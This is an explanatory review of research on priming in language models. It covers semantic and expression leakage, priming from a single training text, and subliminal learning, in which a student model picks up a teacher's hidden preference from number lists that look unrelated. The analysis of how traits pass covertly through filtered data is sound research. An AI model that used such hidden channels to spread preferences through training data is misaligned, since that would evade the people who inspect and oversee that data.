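Ordinary words can change a model's answer to a question they have nothing to do with, even when nobody chose them to cause a mistake. Researchers can measure this effect, called priming, by comparing what the model writes with and without the irrelevant words. They don't need to look inside the model, so the tests work even on commercial models whose weights are secret. The tests can show that priming happens, but not directly whether overlap between the model's representations of concepts causes it.

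### Semantic leakage

When GPT-4o was asked to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). In their other examples, models named eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas, and suggested blueberry pancakes when asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan. Some leaks came from the wrong meaning of a phrase. When told that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and hurt part of her body the next day, GPT-4o said it was her ankle.

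To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 109 test prompts and paired each with a control that leaves out the irrelevant concept. The control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" is "His favorite food is". They used software to score how close in meaning both answers are to "koalas". A pair scores 1 if the answer to the test prompt is closer, 0 if the answer to the control is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The average score is the leak rate. If the extra sentence had no effect, we would expect a leak rate of 50%.

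Gonen and colleagues tested three GPT models and ten Llama models, usually with ten answers per prompt at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. They scored similarity in three ways, and every model was above 50% on all three, with rates from 61.2% to 85.5%. GPT-4o scored 70.4%, 76.9% and 85.0%.

Some answers would be closer to the concept by chance even if the extra sentence had no effect on them, so a leak rate of 76.9% is higher than the share of answers that leaked. If we assume that half of the unaffected answers are closer by chance, GPT-4o's three scores imply that the extra sentence pulled between 41% and 70% of its answers towards the concept. Many of these shifts may be slight, since the measure ignores how much closer an answer gets.

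Two native English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study also compared the answers. For the largest Llama 3 model, their judgments gave a leak rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic scores. They could answer "neither", which pulls the rate towards 50%, while the automatic scores can wrongly count a partial repetition of the prompt as a leak. The two people agreed with each other fairly well, but only moderately with the automatic score used for comparison.

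### Model size, instruction tuning and temperature

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised the leak rate of all five Llama models on all three measures. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this training rewards specific answers, and that leaked answers tend to be more specific.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
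| Llama 2, 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

*Leak rates on one of the three similarity measures, from Gonen and colleagues. The difference for Llama 2 13B was not statistically significant.*

Model size had no consistent effect on leakage. Before instruction tuning, the larger models in the table leaked slightly more, but on another measure the largest of the three Llama 2 models leaked the least.

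The Llama models leaked most when they always output the most likely next word, and generally less at higher temperatures. Leakage in these models therefore affects their most likely answers and is not caused by random sampling. The GPT models showed no clear pattern.

### Expression leakage

An irrelevant sentence's mood, like its subject, can leak into a model's completion. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this expression leakage. They put a positive, neutral or negative sentence before an unrelated, unfinished one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". A classifier then rated the completion's mood. They counted a leak when the completion matched the added sentence's mood more strongly than the control completion did.

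The tests covered 12 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Leak rates were 65% to 77% on 60 sets of prompts written by people, and 61% to 82% on 200 sets built automatically from web text. Chance was again 50%. Negative sentences leaked more than positive ones, especially in models without instruction tuning.

Larger models mostly leaked less. Between the smallest and largest instruction-tuned Llama models, the leak rate fell from 73% to 65% on the first collection and from 80% to 66% on the second. Instruction tuning had mixed effects on the first collection but raised the rate for five of the six models on the second. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information did not reliably help. It lowered the rate in four of 12 comparisons, raised it in six and made no difference in two.

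We would expect some of this behaviour from a model trained on ordinary writing, where neighbouring sentences are usually related. When "The painting reveals" followed a sentence about an angry phone call, a small Llama model continued with a dark secret about the husband's past, as a novelist might well do.

### Concepts that belong to someone else

Inference from a person's tastes does not fully explain answers like the school bus one, even though a man who likes yellow might be very slightly more likely to drive a school bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by attaching the irrelevant concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

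The same thing happened with gender stereotypes. When someone "walked past" a shop or saw an advertisement, and the shop or advertisement had a female association, the share of answers that called the person female rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, coming across the concept had 73% of the effect of engaging with it, for example by shopping at the store. The controls were not perfectly matched, because gender-neutral concepts also moved some predictions slightly towards "female".

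### Whether newer models still leak

The newest model in that study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model a word, such as "violin", and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different words and guessed which story went with a given word. This avoids a weakness of the leak rate, which compares a prompt with an extra sentence to one without it.

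When the models were not told to keep the word secret, the guesser chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models and 78% of the time for Opus 4.6. That is weak evidence of priming, because a writer who receives a word for no stated reason might reasonably use it. In a stricter version, the models were told not to mention the word or hint at it. None of the stories contained the word, but the guesser still chose correctly 78% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 71% for Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.4, it did so 42% of the time, significantly below chance, so that model's stories tended to resemble the secret word less than stories written with other words did.

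Models from early 2026 therefore still leaked, at least in open-ended writing. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because models often told the same joke whatever the word. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Nobody seems to have published the same test on models released since.

Unlike expression leakage, this effect was stronger in larger models. The guesser did no better than chance on stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, but it was right 84% of the time on stories by one with 70 billion.

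### Priming after training on one text

The irrelevant words in all these cases are in the prompt, but a model can also learn an association from a single training text and apply it to later prompts that do not contain that text. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes that claimed people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water.

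The researchers repeated this with 1,320 texts, which they call Outlandish. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, generated them, and they range from true statements to fantastical stories and shuffled words. Each text ends with or contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" or "ramen", with 110 texts per keyword. In each experiment, the researchers added one text to 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training data. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and calculated

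priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before training)

If "vermilion" goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 on every prompt, the score is 100.

Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword at its place in the text. Texts usually primed the model when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little priming when it was higher. The pattern held in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama). It also held among texts with the same keyword, so it is not just a difference between rare and common words. Training on a text three times, spaced 20 batches apart, was enough to produce the pattern.

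Two remedies reduced the priming while the models still learned the text:

- **Rewriting the text.** The new version leads up to the surprising word through related ones. For example, it first calls a ripe banana "a bright red-orange color" and only then vermilion. For the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama.
- **Discarding the largest weight changes.** The researchers cancelled the largest 8% of the changes that training had made to the weights. In PaLM 2, the score fell by a median of 96%, and the model's predictions on Wikipedia text did not get worse.

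The first remedy supports the idea that surprise causes priming, because it makes the keyword less surprising without changing the claim. Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism. A natural explanation is that a model has to change more to learn a surprising word, but they found that priming and memorisation rose together only in PaLM 2, not in Gemma or Llama.

A smaller study by some of the same researchers had already found this kind of priming. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a false claim that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago, and the model then used "79" when stating how fast mammals run. Plausible versions of such texts, and randomly shuffled ones, caused much less priming.

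### Whether overlap explains these cases

Neither Gonen and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured overlap inside a model, and the other signs that a link comes from overlap rather than learning are mostly missing. School buses are yellow, koalas eat eucalyptus, and vermilion is a colour, so the training text or the meaning of the words supports each of these links. Chen and colleagues checked whether text supports the gender stereotypes by using word vectors learned from ordinary text, which linked all 124 of the study's concepts to the expected gender. The "cold feet" example seems to come from shared wording.

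An arbitrary overlap should also differ between separately trained models, but models from different companies leak in similar ways. When Opus 4.6 read stories by DeepSeek V3.2, it matched them to the secret words 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek V3.2 did with its own stories. This would be unlikely if DeepSeek's associations were unique to DeepSeek. The results for model size are mixed, and would be hard to interpret anyway because larger models differ in more than width.

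The leak rate is also unsuited to finding spurious associations in the sense used here, because it counts an answer only if it is close in meaning to the irrelevant concept. If overlap made "koalas" raise the probability of an unrelated answer, such as one about file compression, the leak rate would not count it.

Another mechanism can produce priming. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, and calls this contextual entrainment. In an example from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), an irrelevant mention of Tokyo can make "Tokyo" more likely when the correct answer is Beijing. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models and traced it to 2% to 4% of the attention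 heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens. Switching those heads off reduced the effect without making the models perform worse.

Entrainment can explain at most part of semantic leakage, because copying "yellow" would not by itself produce a school bus. Attention could carry the concept of yellow to where the model names a job, and a learned association could then favour the bus driver. Holtzman and West also suspect that attention is involved, though they did not look inside the models. When they told models to focus on a decoy word, the stories often shifted from the secret word towards the decoy.

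### What an internal measurement would have to show

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines the activations and writing of models told to avoid a concept. The models rarely mentioned the concept, but researchers could still detect it in their activations, and the text was closer to it in meaning than text written without the concept in the prompt. These results show that the concept stayed active, but not that it affected the text because its direction overlaps with those of unrelated concepts.

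To attribute priming to overlap, researchers would need two concepts with no link in the training text, in meaning or in wording. They would have to show that activating one concept raises the readout of the other by the amount their overlap predicts, and that this increase changes the model's answer. Reducing the overlap should also weaken the priming. Gong and colleagues came closest to such a test when they put unrelated words with high overlap in front of sentences.

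The vermilion case needs a different measurement, because training changes the weights. In a simplified model where training changes only the weights that lead directly to the logits, let h be the activations just before "vermilion" in the training text, and h′ the activations at the end of a new prompt. One training step then raises the logit of "vermilion" after the new prompt by

c × (h · h′)

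where c depends on the size of the step and on how wrong the model's prediction was.

Suppose the training text (h) activates "joy" and "a colour comes next", while the prompt about sand (h′) activates "sand" and "a colour comes next". If every feature has strength 1 and a direction of length one that is perpendicular to the others, h · h is 2 and h · h′ is 1. The logit of "vermilion" therefore rises half as much for the sand prompt as for the training text. This rise comes from the feature they share, so priming can happen without any superposition.

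A prompt about jobs might activate "hospital" and "a job comes next". If the directions are perpendicular, h · h′ is zero and "vermilion" gets no boost. If "joy" overlapped with "a job comes next" by 0.05, the boost would be a fortieth of the boost in the original text. Sun and colleagues found that priming was much weaker on prompts with a different theme but did not disappear completely.

That remainder is more likely to come from overlap than the vermilion sand is, although it could also come from features that nearly all the prompts share, such as "a noun comes next". To find out, researchers would have to subtract the contribution of every shared feature and check whether overlap between the remaining ones predicts which prompts the new word spreads to. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) makes a related distinction between two possible reasons why models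 forget old facts while learning new ones. A lack of storage space should cause widespread damage that grows with the number of stored facts, whereas similar representations should cause damage mostly among similar things, as when "vermilion" spreads to other colour prompts.

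## Numbers that change a model's favourite animal

A mention of koalas can lead a model to mention eucalyptus because the two appear together in ordinary text. Numbers are a better test of overlap, because a number such as 087 has no obvious connection with any animal. Researchers began testing pairs of numbers and animals because of subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a preference from training data that seems unrelated to that preference.

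In the best-known version, researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before, although the lists never mention owls. The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Training Qwen2.5 on numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass on a preference.

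In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that some numbers and animals share space in a model's output layer, so raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. They call such pairs entangled tokens. Under their proposal, a number in a prompt might change which animal a model prefers, and training on numbers might transfer a preference. Evidence for the first effect may not support the second.

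### Why output tokens have to overlap

A language model's last step is to multiply its final activations, h, by a matrix that has one row for each token. If u is the row for a token, then

logit of the token = u · h

Llama 3 8B computes about 128,000 logits in this way from 4,096 activations. The matrix therefore has a rank of at most 4,096, so the logits can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

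Suppose a layer with two dimensions has the rows (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "owl" and (0.8, 0.6) for "23". Moving h one unit along the row for "23" raises the logit of "23" by 1, "cat" by 0.8 and "owl" by 0.6. The link works in both directions, since moving one unit along the row for "cat" raises "23" by 0.8. Moving along (0, 1) would raise "23" without affecting "cat", but it would raise "owl" more than "23". The false link from "IN" to "utions" in a tiny language model came from a similar shortage of independent connections.

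However, crowding forces only very small overlaps in a large model. By the Welch bound, 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions must include at least one pair that overlaps by at least about 0.015, and random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. A particular number and animal could overlap much more, but the size of the vocabulary does not show that they do.

### Asking for an animal after giving a number

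Zur and colleagues looked for entangled numbers in Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell the model that it loved owls. They then asked for its favourite animal. Among the numbers it could have answered with, 087 had the highest probability.

They then reversed the test by telling the model that it loved the number and asking the same question. With 087, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely tokens. With 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. They counted 12 of 18 animals as successes.

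Their post doesn't describe a comparison with randomly chosen numbers. That comparison matters because telling the model to love any number at all might make it more likely to name a cat. It is also unsurprising that some number had a noticeable probability when the model was asked about owls, since softmax gives every token a probability above zero, even in a layer with enough dimensions to represent each token separately.

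*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) extended the test to 56 animals in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and reported the number that worked best for each. The animal became more likely in 52 cases as measured by the ratio of probabilities, but in 41 as measured by the difference. The two counts should agree if they describe the same prompts, because a ratio above 1 always means a positive difference.

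Choosing the best number also makes success more likely by chance. If each number were equally likely to raise or lower an animal's probability, independently of the others, the best of ten would raise it 99.9% of the time. Chauhan and Shah compared the number prompts with an empty prompt, so the words "you love" could have contributed to the effect. They say the decisive next test is to use a neutral prompt, such as "the number is 23".

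A comparison across many numbers avoids both problems. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) used the same wording with 1,110 number tokens and 18 animals. For each pair, it measured how likely the number was when the model was told to love the animal, and how likely the animal was when the model was told to love the number. If entanglement works in both directions, the two probabilities should rise together.

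The average correlation was positive but small, at 0.109 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.085 in Llama-3.1-70B. The number in the prompt therefore has some effect on which animal the model chooses, and the link tends to hold in both directions. But large effects, like that of 23 on "cat", are not typical.

The two-way link also did not appear in every model. Qwen3 splits numbers into digits, so Velmurugan scored whole sequences of digits in two small Qwen3 models. For three-digit numbers, the average correlations were −0.050 and −0.048. Averaging the score per digit and mixing numbers of different lengths produced positive correlations, but these disappeared when Velmurugan controlled for length.

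### Whether the output layer makes the link

Readers of Zur and colleagues' post objected that it did not measure overlap in the output matrix. The post showed that an animal could raise a number's probability and that the number could raise the animal's, but either effect could arise elsewhere in the model. One reader suggested comparing how closely the direction for "owl" aligns with the direction for "087" and with those for other numbers.

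A small overlap is also unlikely to be the only cause because the effect on "cat" is so large. For the probability of "cat" to go from 1% to 90%, its logit has to rise by about 6.8 relative to those of all the other tokens. If the rows have equal length and overlap by 0.016, moving h far enough along the row for "23" to do this would raise the logit for "23" by more than 400. Even with an overlap of 0.5, the logit for "23" would rise by almost 14. The prompt asks for an animal, so there is no reason to expect the logit for a number to rise that much.

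Another difficulty is that Qwen-2.5, the model Zur and colleagues used, reads and writes ordinary numbers one digit at a time, so 087 has no row of its own in the output matrix. The model uses the same rows for 0, 8 and 7 when it writes 780. Without help from earlier layers, an overlap between "owl" and individual digits could not link "owl" to 087 in particular.

Llama 3 has a single token for each number of up to three digits, so Velmurugan could make the comparison that readers had asked for. In the 8B model, the overlap between an animal's row and a number's row had an average correlation of 0.188 with how strongly the number raised the animal. In the 70B model, the average was 0.108. A correlation of 0.188 explains about 3.5% of the variation between numbers, and a correlation of 0.108 explains about 1.2%.

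Some of that link was not specific to the animal. Velmurugan subtracted the correlation obtained from the rows of the other 17 animals, which left 0.155 in the 8B model and 0.046 in the 70B model. We would expect a lower value in the 70B model if arbitrary overlap has less influence in a wider layer, but the two models also differ in depth and many other ways.

Even the specific part of the effect could come from learned overlap. Some readers suggested that 087 looks like "OWL" written in digits, and that 121 might be linked to owls because a snowy owl appears on plate 121 of a nineteenth-century book about American birds. Nobody has shown that either link caused the effect, but a number that seems arbitrary may still have associations.

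Chauhan and Shah found stronger evidence that overlap in the output matrix is not enough by itself. They compared an instruction-tuned Llama model with the same model before tuning. Number prompts raised the probability of 18 out of 20 animals in the tuned model but only one in the earlier version, although the two output matrices were almost identical (correlation 0.979). The earlier version may not have treated "you love 23" as an instruction. Either way, something in the other layers has to turn the instruction into a preference before the output matrix can affect the result.

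The link can also persist when the number is written in different tokens. In a student poster, Chooi reports that an entangled number raised an animal's probability from 1% to 93%. The probability was still 75% with the number in Roman numerals, 71% in Chinese and 34% in Thai. This suggests that the model responded partly to the number itself, not just to its token. The features for the number and the animal could still overlap in an earlier layer, or the model could have learned a connection between them. Chooi says the effect persisted only sometimes, so this example may be unusually strong.

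To find where in the model the number's influence reached the answer position, Velmurugan ran pairs of prompts with different numbers and copied the activations at that position from one run into the other. The study then measured how far the final animal scores shifted towards those of the run that supplied the activations, with 1 meaning a full shift. Copying halfway through the model gave a value of 0.04 in the 8B model and 0.77 in the 70B model.

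At that point in the 70B model, however, applying the output matrix to those activations did not yet reveal most of the eventual animal preference. The preference measured this way reached half its final strength only about three-quarters of the way through the model. Later layers therefore seem to convert the number's influence into a form that favours an animal. The experiment does not identify the features involved, so it cannot show whether this conversion relies on overlap between features or on a learned connection.

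A small replication attempt in 2026 also traced logits through the layers, in Llama 3.2 1B. The researcher applied the output matrix to the activations after each layer and compared a prompt about loving an animal with a neutral one. Across ten animals, the difference between the prompts in the animal's logit grew steadily, by an average of 0.18 per layer. For the 50 numbers supposedly most entangled with those animals, the average was only 0.03. If the final activations raised the numbers' logits only because they pointed towards the animal, we would expect the animal and number logits to rise together.

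In the same replication attempt, most of the variation in number logits depended on the animal rather than the number. A prompt about peacocks raised every number's logit by about 9, while one about octopuses raised none of them. The supposedly entangled numbers could therefore just be those with the highest logits in a noisy group. But an equal rise in every number's logit does not change which number is most likely, so any information about the animal would have to lie in the small differences that remain. Velmurugan's results suggest that those differences are not pure noise. The replication attempt was one night's work, and its author did not consider it conclusive.

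Numbers can therefore prime some models to name particular animals, and overlap in the output matrix predicts a small part of the effect in Llama. The claim that this overlap produces the large jumps in Qwen remains unsupported.

### From prompts to training

Zur and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning has three steps:

1. The instruction to love owls raises the probability of "owl" throughout the teacher's output, even when it is writing numbers.
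2. Numbers entangled with "owl" also become more likely, so they appear more often in the lists.
3. Training the student to write those numbers raises the probability of "owl" in the student.

A small change in a number's probability can become noticeable in a large dataset. If the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the number will appear about 60 times in 30,000 samples instead of about 30.

For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in lists from teachers told to love that animal than in lists from other teachers. This supports the second step but not the third, because a number can be more common in the data without transferring the preference.

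Zur and colleagues also point out that number prompts and subliminal learning tended to work for the same animals. They name three that succeeded in both tests (bear, cat and penguin) and three that failed in both (bull, dog and lion). Of the 18 animals, 12 succeeded with prompts and seven with subliminal learning. Even if the results of the two tests were unrelated, we would expect four or five animals to succeed in both and three or four to fail in both.

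They also prevented the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. In GPT-4.1 nano, this reduced the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens seem to contribute to the transfer. But the filter removed all unlikely tokens, so the result does not show that the important ones were entangled with "owl".

Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that the transfer became much weaker when they rearranged the numbers within each answer or across the dataset. This is hard to explain by particular numbers alone, because the numbers were all still there. Their order or context must matter too.

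### The masking test

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that transfer depends on a small share of the tokens in the lists (*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, ICLR 2026). They call these divergence tokens and identify them by comparing teachers with different preferences.

Suppose a cat-loving teacher has written "412, 5" and its next digit is 3. The researchers give the same text to teachers that love other animals and check which digit each would write next. If they would all write 3, that digit gives no information about the teacher's favourite animal. The 3 is a divergence token if any of them would write a different digit, such as a 7 from the owl-loving teacher. The researchers use the other teachers only to find divergence tokens, and include only the cat-loving teacher's lists in the training data. About 5% to 18% of tokens were divergence tokens.

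During ordinary training, every token in the answer affects how the student's weights change. In the masking test, the student still saw the complete lists, but the researchers calculated the training error on only some of the tokens. The preference still transferred when they used only the divergence tokens, but there was little or no transfer when they used only the other tokens, which made up at least 82% of the total.

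The masking test is strong evidence about which tokens carry the preference, but weaker evidence about why a particular 3 makes a student like cats. The test alone does not rule out that some divergence tokens are also entangled tokens, because a digit that every teacher would write could reveal little about which animal the student's own teacher preferred.

Other findings count more directly against the original explanation. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that transfer does not require entanglement between tokens in general, or the gradual leaking of the teacher's probabilities through rare tokens. Training a single early layer was enough to transfer a preference. Small changes to the prompts, such as paraphrasing them, usually suppressed the transfer. The overlap between two rows of the output matrix does not depend on how a prompt is worded, so it cannot explain this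 sensitivity by itself.

### Where the student stores the preference

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence for the divergence-token account and against a simple explanation based on the output layer. The researchers studied LoRA, a training method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use.

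Transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. In one series, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

The effect was not strongest at the lowest rank, which suggests that a shortage of directions in the correction is not the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student reproduces the teacher's numbers by learning the preference that shaped them, while at others it learns the numbers without the preference. They do not know why training leads to one solution or the other.

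The preference also depended on words that have nothing to do with numbers or animals. Students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model, usually lost most of the preference when that prompt was missing. Nief and colleagues then applied the learned correction only at the word "Qwen", which restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. The students had apparently attached the preference to a word that was present throughout their training.

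Nief and colleagues did not test number prompts, so their results are not direct evidence about whether 23 can prime "cat". The claim in their title may also be too strong for commercial models. The effect is stronger and more reliable in models that OpenAI trains through its service, but OpenAI does not disclose the training method.

They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, although Velmurugan found a link between numbers and animals in prompts to the same model family. This is another reason to treat the two effects separately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reported transfer in Llama 3 models after changing how the student was trained, so the failure under the usual method does not show that transfer is impossible in these models.

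Subliminal learning can also occur when the output layer is not crowded. Chauhan and Shah trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that were not used in its training. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match only those three extra outputs on images of random noise. Afterwards, the student recognised 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

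That network computes 13 outputs from 512 neurons, so it has enough room to keep them separate. In a related test, freezing the first layer of weights cut the student's accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%. Freezing the output weights cut it only to 38.2%, a drop within the normal variation between runs. The student needed to start with the same output weights as the teacher, but most of the learning happened earlier in the network. This task is very different from writing numbers, but it shows that subliminal learning does not always require limited output rank.

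### When output overlap does matter

The best evidence for entanglement comes from changing the output matrix. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained student models to imitate a teacher that favoured a particular name, but excluded that name from the training error. The students' average probability for the name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its original level.

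Madl then made the name's row perpendicular to the rows of the tokens it overlapped with. The preference almost disappeared, while equally large changes in random directions had little effect. Showing that an overlap is responsible requires this kind of intervention, which changes the overlap directly and includes a suitable control.

But the overlap in these experiments was probably learned. The neighbouring tokens were often related in meaning, and the effect did not depend on the student and teacher having the same starting weights, whereas an effect of arbitrary overlap probably would.

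Overlap may also help determine which preferences transfer most easily. Velmurugan compared the overlap measurements with published results for students trained on 16 animals. The rank correlation was 0.56, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An existing measure based on steering the model had a higher correlation, 0.77.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports evidence for both accounts in the same experiment, which tested the transfer of a preference for certain answer letters, such as choosing B regardless of the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking divergence tokens reduced the transferred bias to a quarter of its size, which was within the noise. Yet overlap between tokens predicted which letters transferred most strongly. Divergence tokens may therefore be the part of the data that carries a preference, while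 overlap affects how readily it transfers to the student.
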